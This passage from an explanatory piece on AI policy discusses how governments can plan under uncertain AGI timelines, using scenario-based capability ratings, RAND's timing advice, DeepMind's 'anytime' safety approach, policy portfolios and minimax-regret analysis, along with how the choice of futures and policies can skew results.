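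The researchers collected 28 scenarios about four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios for each danger by combining three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether AI acted without human approval. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as shutting off computing power or coordinating with allies. For each pairing of scenario and capability, they asked whether the capability would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

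The same ratings can support different goals. Mengesha and colleagues compared a "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm, with rules that favour decisive action, avoid side effects, prioritise capabilities with no substitute, or insure against existential catastrophe. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be or which future to expect.

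That condition is far from certain, because the team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and supplied the ratings itself. It presents the ranking as an illustration. The study also sets no triggers for when to act. It does suggest deciding in advance which institution would lead the response to each type of crisis, a practical step that takes little effort.

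### Sorting policies by how much they depend on the date

Most advice for governments uses similar ideas without a model. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise in government, facilities for testing AI, monitoring of AI progress and forums for international cooperation should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes longer ones. Officials should state these assumptions and review them as evidence comes in.

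The RAND researchers also match the timing of a policy to its subject:

- Security measures should respond to what AI has shown it can do, even before anyone sells it, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
- Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue steadily, because stopping and starting wastes money and these investments take years to pay off.
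- Labour policies can respond to observed job losses and wage changes, but governments need to prepare the laws and benefit systems years earlier.

The second rule works better for universities than for the European computing centres. Researchers trained in 2028 will still be useful in 2040, but chips bought in 2028 will be obsolete long before then, so the centres' value depends on the date. The third rule assumes that disruption takes years. The RAND researchers acknowledge that if AI replaced many office workers within months, unemployment figures would confirm the problem too late for an ordinary retraining programme to help.

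Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion for AI safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including some in which highly capable AGI arrives before the end of the decade. It therefore calls for an "anytime" approach, in which developers have safety measures they can put in place if AGI comes soon. In computer science, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one if it runs longer. A laboratory following this approach would keep its best current safeguards ready while it works on better ones.

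This protects against starting a 15-year research programme and having nothing to use in the third year. The drawback is that researchers may concentrate on methods that work on today's systems and neglect more fundamental work that would produce results by 2050. How serious this is depends partly on whether today's systems resemble the eventual AGI, which is the capability crux again.

A government or a research field can avoid choosing one date by holding a portfolio of projects, some of which produce results quickly while others need time. One reason to do this is that each person's own forecast covers a wide range of dates, and a plan for the median year alone would ignore much of that range. Uncertainty is also not a good reason for a minister to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient.

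Long projects can be worthwhile even if AGI may arrive before they finish. Suppose a programme takes five years to train a new group of AI inspectors, who would be useful only if they finished before AGI arrived. If the chance of AGI within five years is 20 per cent, the programme keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. It may still be better than a quick project with a much smaller benefit. People who expect AGI soon can answer that preparing for an early arrival deserves more money than its probability alone would justify, because few others are doing it and there is less time to correct mistakes. If AGI arrives late, different companies and governments may also be in charge, so plans tied to today's leaders would lose some of their value.

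A portfolio works well for money and people, which a government can divide, but less well for decisions that conflict. A country that pays one agency to accelerate AI and another to negotiate a slowdown may make its rivals distrust the negotiations without speeding up AI much.

### The choices that no-regret policies leave open

Many AI workshops have looked for actions that would help in several futures, and critics can reasonably suspect that the resulting lists contain whatever nobody objects to. Ratings by Mengesha and colleagues offer some support for this. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under the no-regret rule, but it qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios when the team counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis. Containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share for any capability the team rated. A government that followed the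 no-regret ranking might become very good at mobilising institutions during a disaster but have no means of stopping it.

Coordination can still be worth funding first, because it is cheap and many stronger measures depend on it. An order to shut down a data centre achieves little if nobody knows who has the authority to give it. But the loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and none of those had a substitute. A government that funds only the cheap ones could remain almost as exposed as before.

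*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a larger policy that is also meant to work at any pace of AI progress. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's advance. It would neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict progress towards it. The strategy suits people who disagree about dates, but it assumes that the first country to build AGI would not dominate the others. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots games also disagreed about whether it would. Someone who expects the first country to gain permanent control would regret this strategy whether a rival built AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

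RDM is less open than a list to the charge of avoiding hard choices, because it shows what each policy gives up. Henrik can see that the modest start does 15 points worse than waiting if AGI arrives in 2050, and Sofia can see that it does 25 points worse than the crash programme if AGI arrives in 2028. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods of this kind can repair the "fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public. Seeing a trade-off more clearly might also make people defend their own side harder, and finding out which happens would require a trial with AI policymakers.

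### How probabilities come back

Someone has to decide which futures to include, and that choice can affect the result in much the same way as assigning probabilities. In the loss table, removing 2050 reduces the crash programme's largest regret from 35 to 5 and makes it the preferred policy. An analyst who leaves out 2050 as too unlikely has in effect given it a probability of zero. The same problem affects analyses that count how often a policy fails. If 700 of 1,000 simulated futures have AGI before 2032, a policy that fails only when AGI comes early will look much worse than it would if the dates were evenly spread.

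Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights, so leaving out explicit weights does not make the method neutral. They note that when American emergency planners used 15 national scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Their own scenarios lean towards the UK government's fast-moving Take-Off future and away from Slow Burn, although each would fit at least two of the government's five futures.

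The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds a wartime mobilisation to the table, with losses of 5, 60 and 90. Nobody would choose it under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 85. But its low loss in 2028 raises the modest start's regret for that year from 25 to 40, while the crash programme's largest regret remains 35. The crash programme therefore becomes the choice under minimax regret. An advocate of rapid spending could change the result in this way by proposing an extreme policy that has no chance of being chosen.

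Using explicit probabilities would avoid this trick, because adding the mobilisation does not change anyone's expected loss from the other three policies, though Sofia and Henrik would still disagree about the probabilities. Defenders of RDM do not claim that it removes judgement, but they argue that analysts can publish the list of futures and policies so that others can change it and see whether the answer changes.

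Removing either 2028 or 2035 from the original table leaves the modest start as the choice, but removing 2050 does not. Sofia and Henrik could therefore leave most of their argument about dates unsettled. To choose between the modest start and the crash programme under this rule, they would have to decide whether an arrival as late as 2050 is plausible enough to plan for. Sofia gives it a 10 per cent chance, so she may already agree that it is.
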